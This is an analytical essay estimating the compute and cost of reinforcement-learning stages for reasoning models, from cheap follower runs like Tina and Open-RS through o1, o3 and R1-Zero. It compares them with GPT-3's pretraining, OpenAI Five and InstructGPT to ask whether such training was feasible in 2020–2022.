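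*Tina* (2025) cut the cost further with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own fixed. It used L40S chips at about $1 an hour. Training cost $84 with data from an earlier project, DeepScaleR, and as little as $15 with data from Open-RS. Testing each $15 model cost another $17. A failed experiment can cost more than training and testing a successful model. In *Tina-Open-RS3-long-completion*, upup-ashton-wang (2025) logged a run with longer responses that crashed after almost 31 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. If it used all eight, it took about 246 GPU-hours, compared with about 15 for the cheapest successful run.

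DeepScaleR was a much larger effort. *JustRL* (2025) lists its settings as 1,750 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 responses per problem. That makes 1.8 million responses, a third of R1-Zero's number. If responses averaged 5,000 tokens, the run generated 9 billion tokens and took about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (*JustRL* gives only 2.2 billion tokens, apparently because it counted one response per problem instead of eight.) *JustRL* trained the same 1.5B model for 4,380 steps with a simpler method and reached an average of 54.9% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 44.9% for DeepScaleR.

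| Run from the distilled 1.5B model | Chip time | A100-hours, by speed | FLOP | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, cheapest runs | 15 L40S-hours | 17 | 0.1–0.4 × 10¹⁹ | $15 |
| Open-RS | up to 96 A40-hours | up to 46 | up to 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | $42 |
| Tina, DeepScaleR data | 84 L40S-hours | 97 | 0.5–2.2 × 10¹⁹ | $84 |
| DeepScaleR | not converted | not converted | about 11 × 10¹⁹ | not converted |

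None of these sums includes the earlier training that taught the starting model to reason. Training R1-Zero and creating the fine-tuning data together took 106,000 GPU-hours, or $212,000, about 5,000 times the cost of Open-RS. Fine-tuning a 1.5B model on R1's reasoning samples, with two passes over their 4.1 billion tokens, takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least seven times as much as Open-RS later used for RL.

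Anyone working in 2025 could reasonably ignore that bill, since DeepSeek had paid it and given the models away. But in 2021 there was no reasoning model to imitate, so the $15 and $42 runs are almost no evidence of what a laboratory could have done then. Projects such as s1 and Sky-T1, which also made headlines as cheap reasoning models, are even weaker evidence because they used no RL and only fine-tuned Qwen models on solutions written by stronger models.

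The starting model also makes before-and-after scores hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that the distilled 1.5B model scored 20.0% on AIME with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, but 2.5% with a limit of 3,000. Part of the gain from RL on such a model may come simply from getting it to finish its responses within the limit.

Later work has made small gains by reusing RL runs that others had paid for. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) combined saved versions of a model from a finished RL run into a new model. For a small DeepSeek model, this raised the best AIME score from 50.8% to 54.2%, or about one more problem out of 30, without further RL training.

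### What Qwen could do before RL

The runs that start from plain base models also rely on earlier training. Nearly all of them use Qwen, and sceptics argue that RL mostly brings out skills that Qwen acquired in pretraining. If so, the few hundred dollars spent on RL covered only the last small part of the work, after Alibaba had paid for the pretraining.

There is good evidence for this. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Sea AI Lab searched for phrases such as "check again" in responses from base models, which had received no RL. The Qwen2.5 models used them most often, whereas Meta's Llama-3.1-8B used none. Liu and colleagues later found similar phrases in responses from V3's base model, so RL did not have to create self-checking in R1-Zero either. When Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in a similar way, its responses became shorter at first. The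 base model tended to mix program code into its prose, and RL quickly suppressed this.

The prompt format also distorts the comparison. Most projects wrap each problem in a template that tells the model to reason step by step. Liu and colleagues found that without a template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 38.2% over the five tests instead of 26.5%, perhaps because Alibaba's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by answers. Removing the template would therefore have produced almost half of Oat-Zero's apparent 25-point gain without any RL. They also found that a 1.5B Qwen model with the Qwen template improved most on hard tests after RL on grade-school arithmetic, though such easy problems are very unlikely to have taught it competition mathematics.

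Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained about 21 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with about 29 points when only correct answers were rewarded. Llama models gained little or nothing. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but the way GRPO limits the size of each update favours, on balance, what the model already tends to do. One of Qwen's existing tendencies was to work through problems in code, and its answers were more often correct when it did.

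Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 50.6% on MATH-500 with the Qwen template and 69.0% without it. Removing the template thus added 18.4 points, which makes the 21-point gain from random rewards less mysterious.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a further explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and in more than half of the cases it completed the text word for word. Many of the problems were evidently in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not.

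That result rules out the strongest version of the sceptics' reply, that the reward hardly matters. Oat-Zero's AIME score is also evidence against it, though the test has only 30 problems. Removing the template raises the base model's score to just 20% (the table prints 0.2, but only 20 is consistent with the row's average), so most of the rise to 43.3% came from training. TinyZero's Countdown puzzles use randomly drawn numbers, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its success.

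With correct rewards, RL made Qwen much more reliable at using skills it already had, and the training took a few days on one machine. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B the same kind of training, its average score rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%.

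## OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the larger runs that followed

DeepSeek eventually published enough settings for outsiders to reconstruct R1-Zero's training. OpenAI revealed far less about o1, released four months before R1, and o3, released in April 2025. It showed that both models' performance rose with training compute, but didn't give the compute in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. Estimates of their RL compute therefore rely on ratios, comparisons with other companies' models and a remark by a competitor.

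### What OpenAI disclosed

The first chart appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), the announcement of o1. It plots o1's accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against training compute. The compute axis shows no amounts and is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Accuracy rises fairly steadily with compute. By the end of training, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time.

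OpenAI also called the training "highly data-efficient", meaning that it needed few problems. Such training can still use a lot of compute. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes this point about Alibaba's Qwen3. One of Qwen3's RL stages used fewer than 4,000 questions, but each had to be hard but within the model's reach, and finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and repeated sampling.

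The second disclosure came with o3. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its launch post that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". During the launch livestream, it showed a chart of both models. According to Epoch AI, the chart puts the final version of o3 at ten times o1's compute, and the presenters did not explain the axis further.

The tenfold increase in compute is OpenAI's own claim, as is the finding that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 when outside experts tested both on difficult practical tasks. OpenAI had also trained o3 to use tools such as web search and to think for longer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra compute alone.

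### Why the axis probably shows RL compute

Epoch AI argues that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone, rather than each model's total compute, including pretraining. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved around 25% of the AIME problems. Suppose the axis showed total compute and o3's total was 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs at the time. The early o1 would then have used 10²² FLOP, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's pretraining compute, and would still have beaten the fully pretrained GPT-4o. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 whose pretraining had barely begun, which makes little sense as an experiment.

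The size of the step from o1 to o3 also suggests that the axis does not show total compute. If it did, and the two models had the same base model, o3's RL must have taken more than nine times as much compute as its pretraining. But Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that laboratories were spending little on RL compared with pretraining. The axis could still show total compute if o3 had a much larger base model, but OpenAI's launch post describes the increase as repeating the scaling of its GPT models "this time in RL", which is hard to read as a statement about pretraining.

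Even if we know what the axis measures, the chart doesn't give an absolute figure. It would look the same whether o1 took 10²² FLOP of RL and o3 took 10²³, or they took 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. It is also unclear whether OpenAI is measuring FLOP or GPU-hours, and whether it includes discarded responses.

### Estimating o1 from R1

As a baseline, Epoch AI used its earlier estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL of R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. Ten times as much would put o3 at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the compute of V3's entire pretraining. Epoch AI did not give a figure for either OpenAI model, but it concluded that they were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs. It based this partly on two RL stages it knew to be above 10²³ FLOP, those of R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

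That estimate was about 49 times too high in FLOP and about five times too high in GPU-hours. The same reasoning gives much lower figures for OpenAI's models when R1-Zero's reconstructed compute is the baseline.

| Baseline for o1 | o1's RL | o3's RL, at ten times o1's |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's original R1 estimate | 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 490,000 GPU-hours | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.9 million GPU-hours |
| R1-Zero as reconstructed | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 101,000 GPU-hours | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 1.0 million GPU-hours |

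The second row depends on the assumption that o1 resembled R1-Zero, and o1 may well have taken more compute. OpenAI charged much more for o1 than DeepSeek did for R1, which suggests a larger model, and a larger model takes more compute to generate each token. Patel and AJ expect the big laboratories to keep using variants of PPO, which OpenAI invented. Using PPO with a full-sized value model would raise the multiplier from 8 to about 14. DeepSeek also had fewer chips, so it had more reason to save compute. But OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and may have found efficiencies that DeepSeek had not.

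The chart provides weak evidence about the size of o3's RL run. If that run took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the chart implies that the earliest version of o1 had used only 1.3 × 10¹⁹. On a model with 100 billion active parameters (a guess, since OpenAI has not published the number), that is enough for about 16 million tokens, or 8,000 responses of 2,000 tokens. So few responses probably could not have raised a model's score from GPT-4o's 9% to 25%. Either OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL began, or o3's RL used well over ten times as much compute as R1-Zero's.

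A higher estimate assumes that o1 had three times V3's active parameters, three times as many generated tokens as R1-Zero, and PPO's higher multiplier. o1 would then have taken about 16 times as much compute as R1-Zero, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put o3 at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These inputs are illustrative, and OpenAI has published nothing that rules out a figure outside the range.

### Amodei's $1 million

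The closest thing to an insider's estimate came in January 2025 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on the RL stage: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He also thought that o1 and R1 were similar in scale, and that R1 had probably been very cheap to make once DeepSeek had V3.

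Epoch AI was unsure whether the two sums described particular models or were only illustrative. Amodei could speak with authority only about Anthropic, and he had a reason to play down R1, because his essay defended American export controls on chips and argued that R1 was less impressive engineering than V3. But DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero cost $202,000, which supports him on cost because it falls between his two sums.

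If o1's RL did cost $1 million, that money would have bought 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, about five times as many as R1-Zero used. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, those hours would provide between 9 × 10²² and 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At R1-Zero's lower efficiency, they would provide about 6 × 10²² FLOP. All these figures apply to a company that already has a strong pretrained model, a condition Amodei states.

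### Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and MiniMax-M1

Several companies that followed OpenAI and DeepSeek gave more detail. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model with 253 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia first removed or shrank parts of the model to make it faster, then trained it on 153 billion tokens to recover lost performance. Next, it fine-tuned the model on solutions written by R1 and other models. This brought Ultra close to R1's performance but not beyond it, so Nvidia added reasoning RL, mostly on scientific questions.

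The RL stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours on 576 H100s, which is ten days and $280,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Nvidia first discarded every problem that a smaller model in the same family solved at least three-quarters of the time, then trained on progressively harder problems. In each round the model wrote 16 responses to each of 72 problems. The resulting model outperformed R1 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

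Nvidia's speed measurement suggests that Epoch AI's figure for this stage, 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed 30% utilisation, is too high. Nvidia reported a peak generation speed of 32 tokens per second "per GPU per prompt". This most likely means 32 tokens per second for each GPU, because 72 problems were spread over 72 eight-GPU machines, so each machine handled one problem at a time. If every GPU had generated at that speed for all 140,000 hours, the run would have produced 16 billion tokens, and the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The true figure should be lower, because Nvidia also needed some of those hours for learning.

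Epoch AI puts the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The RL used about 0.4% of that amount by Epoch AI's estimate, and less than 0.1% by the speed-based ceiling. Repairing the shrunken model took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the ceiling for RL.

Microsoft used far less RL, as described in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4, an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters, on over 1.4 million responses with reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. It then trained that model on mathematics with 90 steps of GRPO to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Each step used 64 problems and 8 responses per problem, so the 90 steps used 46,080 responses in total.

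Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's run used about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on a multiplier of 6 and an average of 10,000 tokens per response, taken from the middle of a graph. A multiplier of 10 is more suitable because the run penalised drift from a reference model. This raises the estimate to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 90–370 H100-hours at 5–20% utilisation. Even if every response had reached the limit of about 31,700 tokens, the total would have been only 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

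Those 90 steps raised the model's AIME score by more than ten points, and further training brought no improvement. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Microsoft chose the saved version of the model with the best score on AIME 2024, and Abdin and colleagues warn that repeated tests of the same model can differ by five to ten points. The earlier fine-tuning on 16 billion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, some twenty times as much as the RL.

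Neither model is evidence of how much RL o1 needed, because both learned from the output of existing reasoning models before their own RL began. They are followers like Open-RS and Tina, but larger. Their results do show that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to the size of the RL stage behind it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus used roughly 1/200 of R1-Zero's RL compute, measured in FLOP, and comes close to R1 on the 2025 AIME.

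*Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 258,000 H800-hours for M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. That is about two and a half times as many as R1-Zero used, and would yield between 5 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 5–20% utilisation. M1's cost of $0.53 million also lies between Amodei's two sums.

### How fast the RL share grew

At the end of 2024, post-training took up an almost negligible share of compute in some well-known models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts it at 0.2% of all GPU-hours. R1's training raised the share to about 5%. Epoch AI expected this growth to continue. If RL compute kept rising tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, around fourfold a year.

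That forecast started from the inflated R1 estimate. The corrected starting point is 49 times lower, or 1.7 factors of ten, which delays the point at which RL catches up by five to eight months at the same pace. That delay is short, but it assumes that growth stays that fast, and Epoch AI itself raised the possibility that developers would run short of suitable problems.

Amodei was more definite about the direction, writing that companies were working to raise spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. This is an industry executive's statement of intent and does not show that any such runs were completed. The amounts are consistent with the estimated cost of RL at the scale of the largest pretraining runs. At 5–20% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP of RL would cost between $280 million and $1.1 billion.

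Larger RL runs also add costs that FLOP and GPU-hours don't measure. Patel and AJ describe training in which the model uses a browser or other software for hours at a time. Most of these environments run on separate servers with ordinary processors, and an AI chip may sit idle until the environment responds. Laboratories also pay people with doctorates in science and engineering to write questions and marking schemes.

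Growth has not been uniform. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Those nine days include fine-tuning and preference training as well as RL. Pretraining still accounted for most of the GPU-hours. Evaluations took a growing share of the compute during post-training because reasoning models write long answers to test questions.

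*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, lists 763 GPU-hours for the RL run behind the released version. Supervised fine-tuning took about 17,200 GPU-hours and continued pretraining about 35,100, so RL made up 1.4% of the recorded total. These figures exclude tests and discarded runs. Even in 2026, a developer could release a reasoning model with an RL stage less than a hundredth the size of R1-Zero's.

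### Where RL outgrew the earlier budgets

Whether a laboratory could have discovered earlier that RL produces strong reasoning depends partly on how the compute used in the first successful runs compares with the budgets of 2020 to 2023. Companies now use, or plan to use, larger amounts to compete at the frontier, but a laboratory in 2021 would not have needed that much compute to learn that the method worked.

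The next table compares both with the pretraining of three earlier models: OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), Google's PaLM (2022) and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023). It converts their pretraining FLOP into H800-hours, assuming the 35% utilisation that DeepSeek achieved in V3's pretraining. Using hours on the same chip accounts for RL's less efficient use of hardware, which a comparison in FLOP would not.

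| Run | Stage | H800-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL | 101,000 | disclosed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL | 140,000 (on H100s) | disclosed |
| GPT-3 | pretraining | 250,000 | calculated from 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MiniMax-M1 | RL | 258,000 | disclosed |
| o1, if its RL cost $1 million | RL | 500,000 | assumed |
| Llama 2 70B | pretraining | 670,000 | calculated from 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
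| o3, at ten times R1-Zero | RL | 1.0 million | assumed |
| PaLM | pretraining | 2.0 million | calculated from 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| o3, at ten times a $1 million o1 | RL | 5 million | assumed |
| An RL stage costing $100 million | RL | 50 million | hypothetical, at $2 an hour |

R1-Zero took about 40% as many H800-hours as GPT-3's pretraining would have taken, although it needed only 4% as many FLOP. MiniMax-M1's RL took nearly the same number of hours as GPT-3 would have. PaLM's pretraining used several times as much compute as any of the three disclosed RL runs, or as o1, if o1 cost $1 million. In the higher case, o1 would have taken 16 times as many hours as R1-Zero, or 1.6 million, which is still less than PaLM's total.

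The first signs of the effect may have taken far less compute. The earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's RL compute. If o3 took 5 million GPU-hours, that is about 500 GPU-hours, or $1,000 at $2 an hour. The discovery surely cost more, because OpenAI's researchers would have made many attempts before one worked, and they may have prepared the model for RL with fine-tuning that the chart does not count. But an early version that solved 25% of AIME problems would have been enough to show that more RL was worth trying.

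Estimates of the chip time used for o3's RL fall on either side of PaLM's pretraining. On the lowest estimate, o3's RL took more chip time than pretraining Llama 2 70B but only half as much as PaLM. If o1's RL cost $1 million, o3's took two and a half times as much chip time as PaLM. At current rental prices, RL exceeds the equivalent of GPT-3's pretraining at about $0.5 million and PaLM's at about $4 million. These thresholds apply to RL on a base model like V3, with 37 billion active parameters. GPT-3 and PaLM used all of their 175 billion and 540 billion parameters for every token, so generating the same number of responses with either would have taken several times more arithmetic.

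For runs larger than o3's, the choice of estimate hardly matters. Another tenfold increase would take at least 10 million H800-hours, five times the compute used to pretrain PaLM. Amodei expected spending to reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and each $100 million would buy at least 25 times PaLM's pretraining compute.

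## GPT-3 and OpenAI's budget from 2020 to 2022

By mid-2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, which was ten times as large as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. OpenAI had also finished a very large reinforcement learning (RL) project on a video game. Whether it could have paid for reasoning RL then depends on how much GPT-3 cost, how much an R1-Zero-sized RL stage would have cost on a model of that design, and how much OpenAI was already willing to spend on RL.

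### What GPT-3 cost to train

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. This matches the paper's own total, which it also expresses as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

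The best figure for GPT-3's chip time comes from a Google paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which lists 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million V100-hours. OpenAI had measured 24.6 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, about 20% of the V100's peak. The 14.8 days were probably calculated rather than logged, since dividing the total FLOP by the measured speed and the number of chips gives exactly that figure. Any interruptions would have made the actual run longer.

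Other estimates differ mainly in the utilisation they assume. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li's overview for the cloud company Lambda, estimated 355 years on a single V100 (3.1 million hours), which implies a utilisation of about 22%. *Carbontracker* (2020) divided the same FLOP by the peak speed of the fastest V100, 130 trillion FLOP per second, which gives about 670,000 hours. This is a lower bound, because no large training run gets close to peak speed.

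Li estimated that the run would cost $4.6 million at the cheapest cloud rental rate on the market, about $1.50 per V100-hour. A later estimate of what OpenAI actually paid for the final run is $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million. For 3.55 million chip-hours, $12 million is about $3.40 an hour, more than twice Li's rate, so the difference in hourly price could explain most of the gap between the two estimates.

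A company that owns its chips, or has a private deal for them, pays less than the public rental price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore prefer to count the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Their estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. Their depreciation rate is about 32% a year, and GPT-3's pretraining occupied 405 chip-years. At an assumed 2020 value of $10,000 to $20,000 per V100, including its share of the server and network, the hardware lost $1.3 million to $2.6 million. Patterson and colleagues put the energy at 1,287 megawatt-hours, which adds about $130,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

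These costs cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which for GPT-3 would mean 4.3 to 14 million V100-hours. They also estimated staff costs for four models, including GPT-3, and found that salaries and equity made up 29–49% of the total.

### An R1-Zero-sized stage on GPT-3

A reinforcement learning stage the size of R1-Zero's, with 43 billion generated tokens, would have taken 6.0 × 10²² FLOP on GPT-3 at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 19% of the compute used to pretrain it. This estimate ignores the fact that GPT-3 could not handle such long responses.

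On DeepSeek-V3, the same stage took only 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 is a dense model, with all 175 billion parameters active, so each token takes 4.7 times as much arithmetic as on V3. Generating and learning from a response of 8,000 tokens takes 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on GPT-3 and 2.4 × 10¹⁵ on V3. Sparse models existed in 2020, including Google's GShard, a translation model with about 600 billion parameters. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training GShard took about 45 times fewer processor-years than training GPT-3.

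OpenAI would also have needed a different algorithm, since GRPO dates from 2024. With PPO and a value model as large as GPT-3, the multiplier rises from 8 to about 14, and the compute for the reinforcement learning stage rises to a third of that used for pretraining.

The comparison looks worse for RL when measured in chip time. The table uses Patterson and colleagues' figure for pretraining, two assumed utilisations for RL, and Li's price of about $1.50 an hour.

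| Stage | Utilisation | V100-hours | Relative to pretraining | Cost at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining | 20% (measured) | 3.55 million | 100% | $5.3 million |
| R1-Zero-sized stage | 3.5% (as in R1-Zero) | 3.8 million | 106% | $5.7 million |
| R1-Zero-sized stage | 10% (assumed) | 1.3 million | 37% | $2.0 million |

The RL stage uses 19% as many FLOPs as pretraining, but it takes a larger percentage of pretraining's chip time because each RL FLOP occupies a chip for longer. That percentage is 19% multiplied by the ratio of pretraining utilisation to RL utilisation. At 10% utilisation, RL uses the chips half as efficiently as pretraining did, so the percentage doubles to about 38%. Below about 3.7% utilisation, the RL stage takes more chip time than pretraining.

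Two differences suggest a figure above 3.5%. A V100 can perform about 140 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte from memory, half as many as an H800, so less of its speed goes unused when memory limits generation. GPT-3 also doesn't divide tokens among experts.

Memory capacity is the larger problem. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten 32-gigabyte V100s can hold. For every token of an unfinished response, the GPUs also have to store two lists of 12,288 numbers for each of the model's 96 layers. This takes 4.7 megabytes per token, or 38 gigabytes for a response of 8,000 tokens. Sixteen of these V100s would have room for the model and about four such responses.

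Because so few responses would share each fetch of the parameters, generation would use about 2% of the chips' peak speed. If the learning step ran at 20%, as pretraining did, the whole loop would average about 6%. A group of 32 chips could hold about 17 responses at once, which would raise the average to about 10%. These rough estimates leave out communication between chips and time spent waiting for the longest response. The 10% row is therefore close to the best OpenAI could have expected with responses of this length, and 3.5% is pessimistic but possible.

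### The 2,048-token limit

OpenAI could not have run this stage in 2020 even with unlimited money. GPT-3's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is 2,048 tokens, and both the problem and the response have to fit in it. Even R1-Zero's first response limit was 16 times as long as that window.

The limit greatly reduces the compute that RL needs. If responses had averaged 1,750 tokens, 5.3 million of them would have totaled 9.3 billion tokens and taken 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Even if every response had filled the window, the share would have been under 5%. The estimate for R1-Zero itself happens to be the same, because GPT-3 needs 4.7 times as much arithmetic per token, while R1-Zero's responses are 4.6 times as long.

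On V100s, this shorter stage would have taken about 290,000 GPU-hours at 10% utilisation, or 830,000 at 3.5%. This is 8% or 23% of the pretraining time, and would have cost $0.4 million or $1.2 million at Li's price. The higher utilisation is also easier to reach with the shorter stage, because sixteen V100s could hold about 16 maximum-length responses instead of four.

A short context window also limits what RL can achieve. R1-Zero's responses grew longer as it improved, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's performance jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit. GPT-3's window was too short for responses that long, but it would not have ruled out RL altogether. Oat-Zero-7B improved at competition mathematics with responses of at most 3,000 tokens, and number puzzles like TinyZero's need far fewer.

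Prompt length might have been a more immediate difficulty. Brown and colleagues usually showed GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task, as many as would fit in the context window. Including that many examples in an RL run would have left little room for reasoning. DeepSeek's prompt for R1-Zero contained only a brief instruction and the problem. OpenAI would probably have had to fine-tune GPT-3 on some written solutions first, so that it would answer in a checkable format without examples.

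OpenAI could also have extended GPT-3's context window. DeepSeek extended V3's using about 4% as many GPU hours as pretraining took. On GPT-3, however, longer responses would have brought back the memory problem, because each additional token would have needed 4.7 megabytes.

### What OpenAI had already spent on RL

OpenAI had run RL on a comparable scale before GPT-3. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 mostly by playing against itself. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and beat the world champions in April 2019.

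By then the project had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is 21% of the compute OpenAI later used to pretrain GPT-3. It is also more than the 690 petaflop/s-days that the full R1-Zero-sized stage would take on GPT-3, even with responses longer than GPT-3 could produce.

The 770 petaflop/s-days cover only the learning step, so they understate the project's total compute. The GPUs that did the learning accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. About as many GPUs ran the model to choose its moves, and CPUs ran the games. Each of these accounted for roughly another 30%. The comparable figure for the R1-Zero-sized stage on GPT-3, also counting only the learning step, is about 520 petaflop/s-days.

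OpenAI Five's total compute includes a lot of retraining, because OpenAI kept changing the model and Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game. After the championship match in 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings to check that its training procedure worked. This run, called Rerun, took 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. DeepSeek later used no more compute than Rerun to teach V3 to reason. Training R1-Zero took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is also about 150 petaflop/s-days, or about 110 for the learning step alone.

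The GPU-hours can be estimated from the paper's batch sizes. Each learning GPU handled 1,920 game steps per batch, and Rerun's batches contained about 983,000 steps, so it must have used 512 GPUs for learning. Over the 55 days from 18 May to 12 July 2019, that is about 680,000 GPU-hours, or roughly twice that including the GPUs that chose the moves. OpenAI Five used between 512 and 1,536 learning GPUs over 180 days, which is between 2.2 and 6.6 million GPU-hours for learning alone. These chips were older, so the hours aren't equivalent to R1-Zero's 101,000 H800-hours, but OpenAI was clearly willing to occupy hardware for that long.

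The comparison with OpenAI Five is less informative about engineering. OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and used its compute on an enormous amount of play. A model that small fits on a single chip, whereas RL on GPT-3 required software that could generate text with a model spread over a dozen or more chips and then update it.

By early 2022, OpenAI had software that could train GPT-3 with RL. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples and ranked responses, and OpenAI then used PPO to train the model towards the responses people preferred. This was RL on the full 175-billion-parameter model, but it was not reasoning RL, because the reward came from human preferences rather than checked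 answers.

The RL stage took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the fine-tuning on written examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. Together they used less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. According to the paper, this was a good use of compute, because the training made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have.

| Work | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining | Basis |
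|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3,640 | 100% | disclosed |
| OpenAI Five, learning step only (2019) | 6.7 × 10²² | 770 | 21% | disclosed |
| R1-Zero-sized stage on GPT-3 | 6.0 × 10²² | 690 | 19% | calculated |
| The same with 1,750-token responses | 1.3 × 10²² | 150 | 4% | calculated |
| Rerun, learning step only (2019) | 1.3 × 10²² | 150 | 4% | disclosed |
| R1-Zero on DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3 × 10²² | 150 | 4% | calculated |
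| InstructGPT's RL stage (2022) | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 60 | 1.6% | disclosed |

InstructGPT's RL stage used about 40% as much compute as R1-Zero. An RL stage that trained GPT-3 with 1,750-token responses would have used two and a half times as much compute as InstructGPT's, but still only a fifth of what OpenAI had used for Dota 2.

OpenAI had even more to spend by the end of 2022. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy, on hardware that had cost about $800 million to buy. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million to $100 million. The most expensive version of the RL stage on GPT-3 would have cost $5.7 million, about a seventh of the $40 million estimate.

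### Checked answers in 2021

OpenAI also came close to reasoning RL itself. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems with written solutions. They used it to train GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the written solutions to the 7,500 training problems.
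2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator and label each one correct or incorrect, going only by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict from a solution's text whether it is correct.

For each new problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the verifier picked the most promising one. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned.

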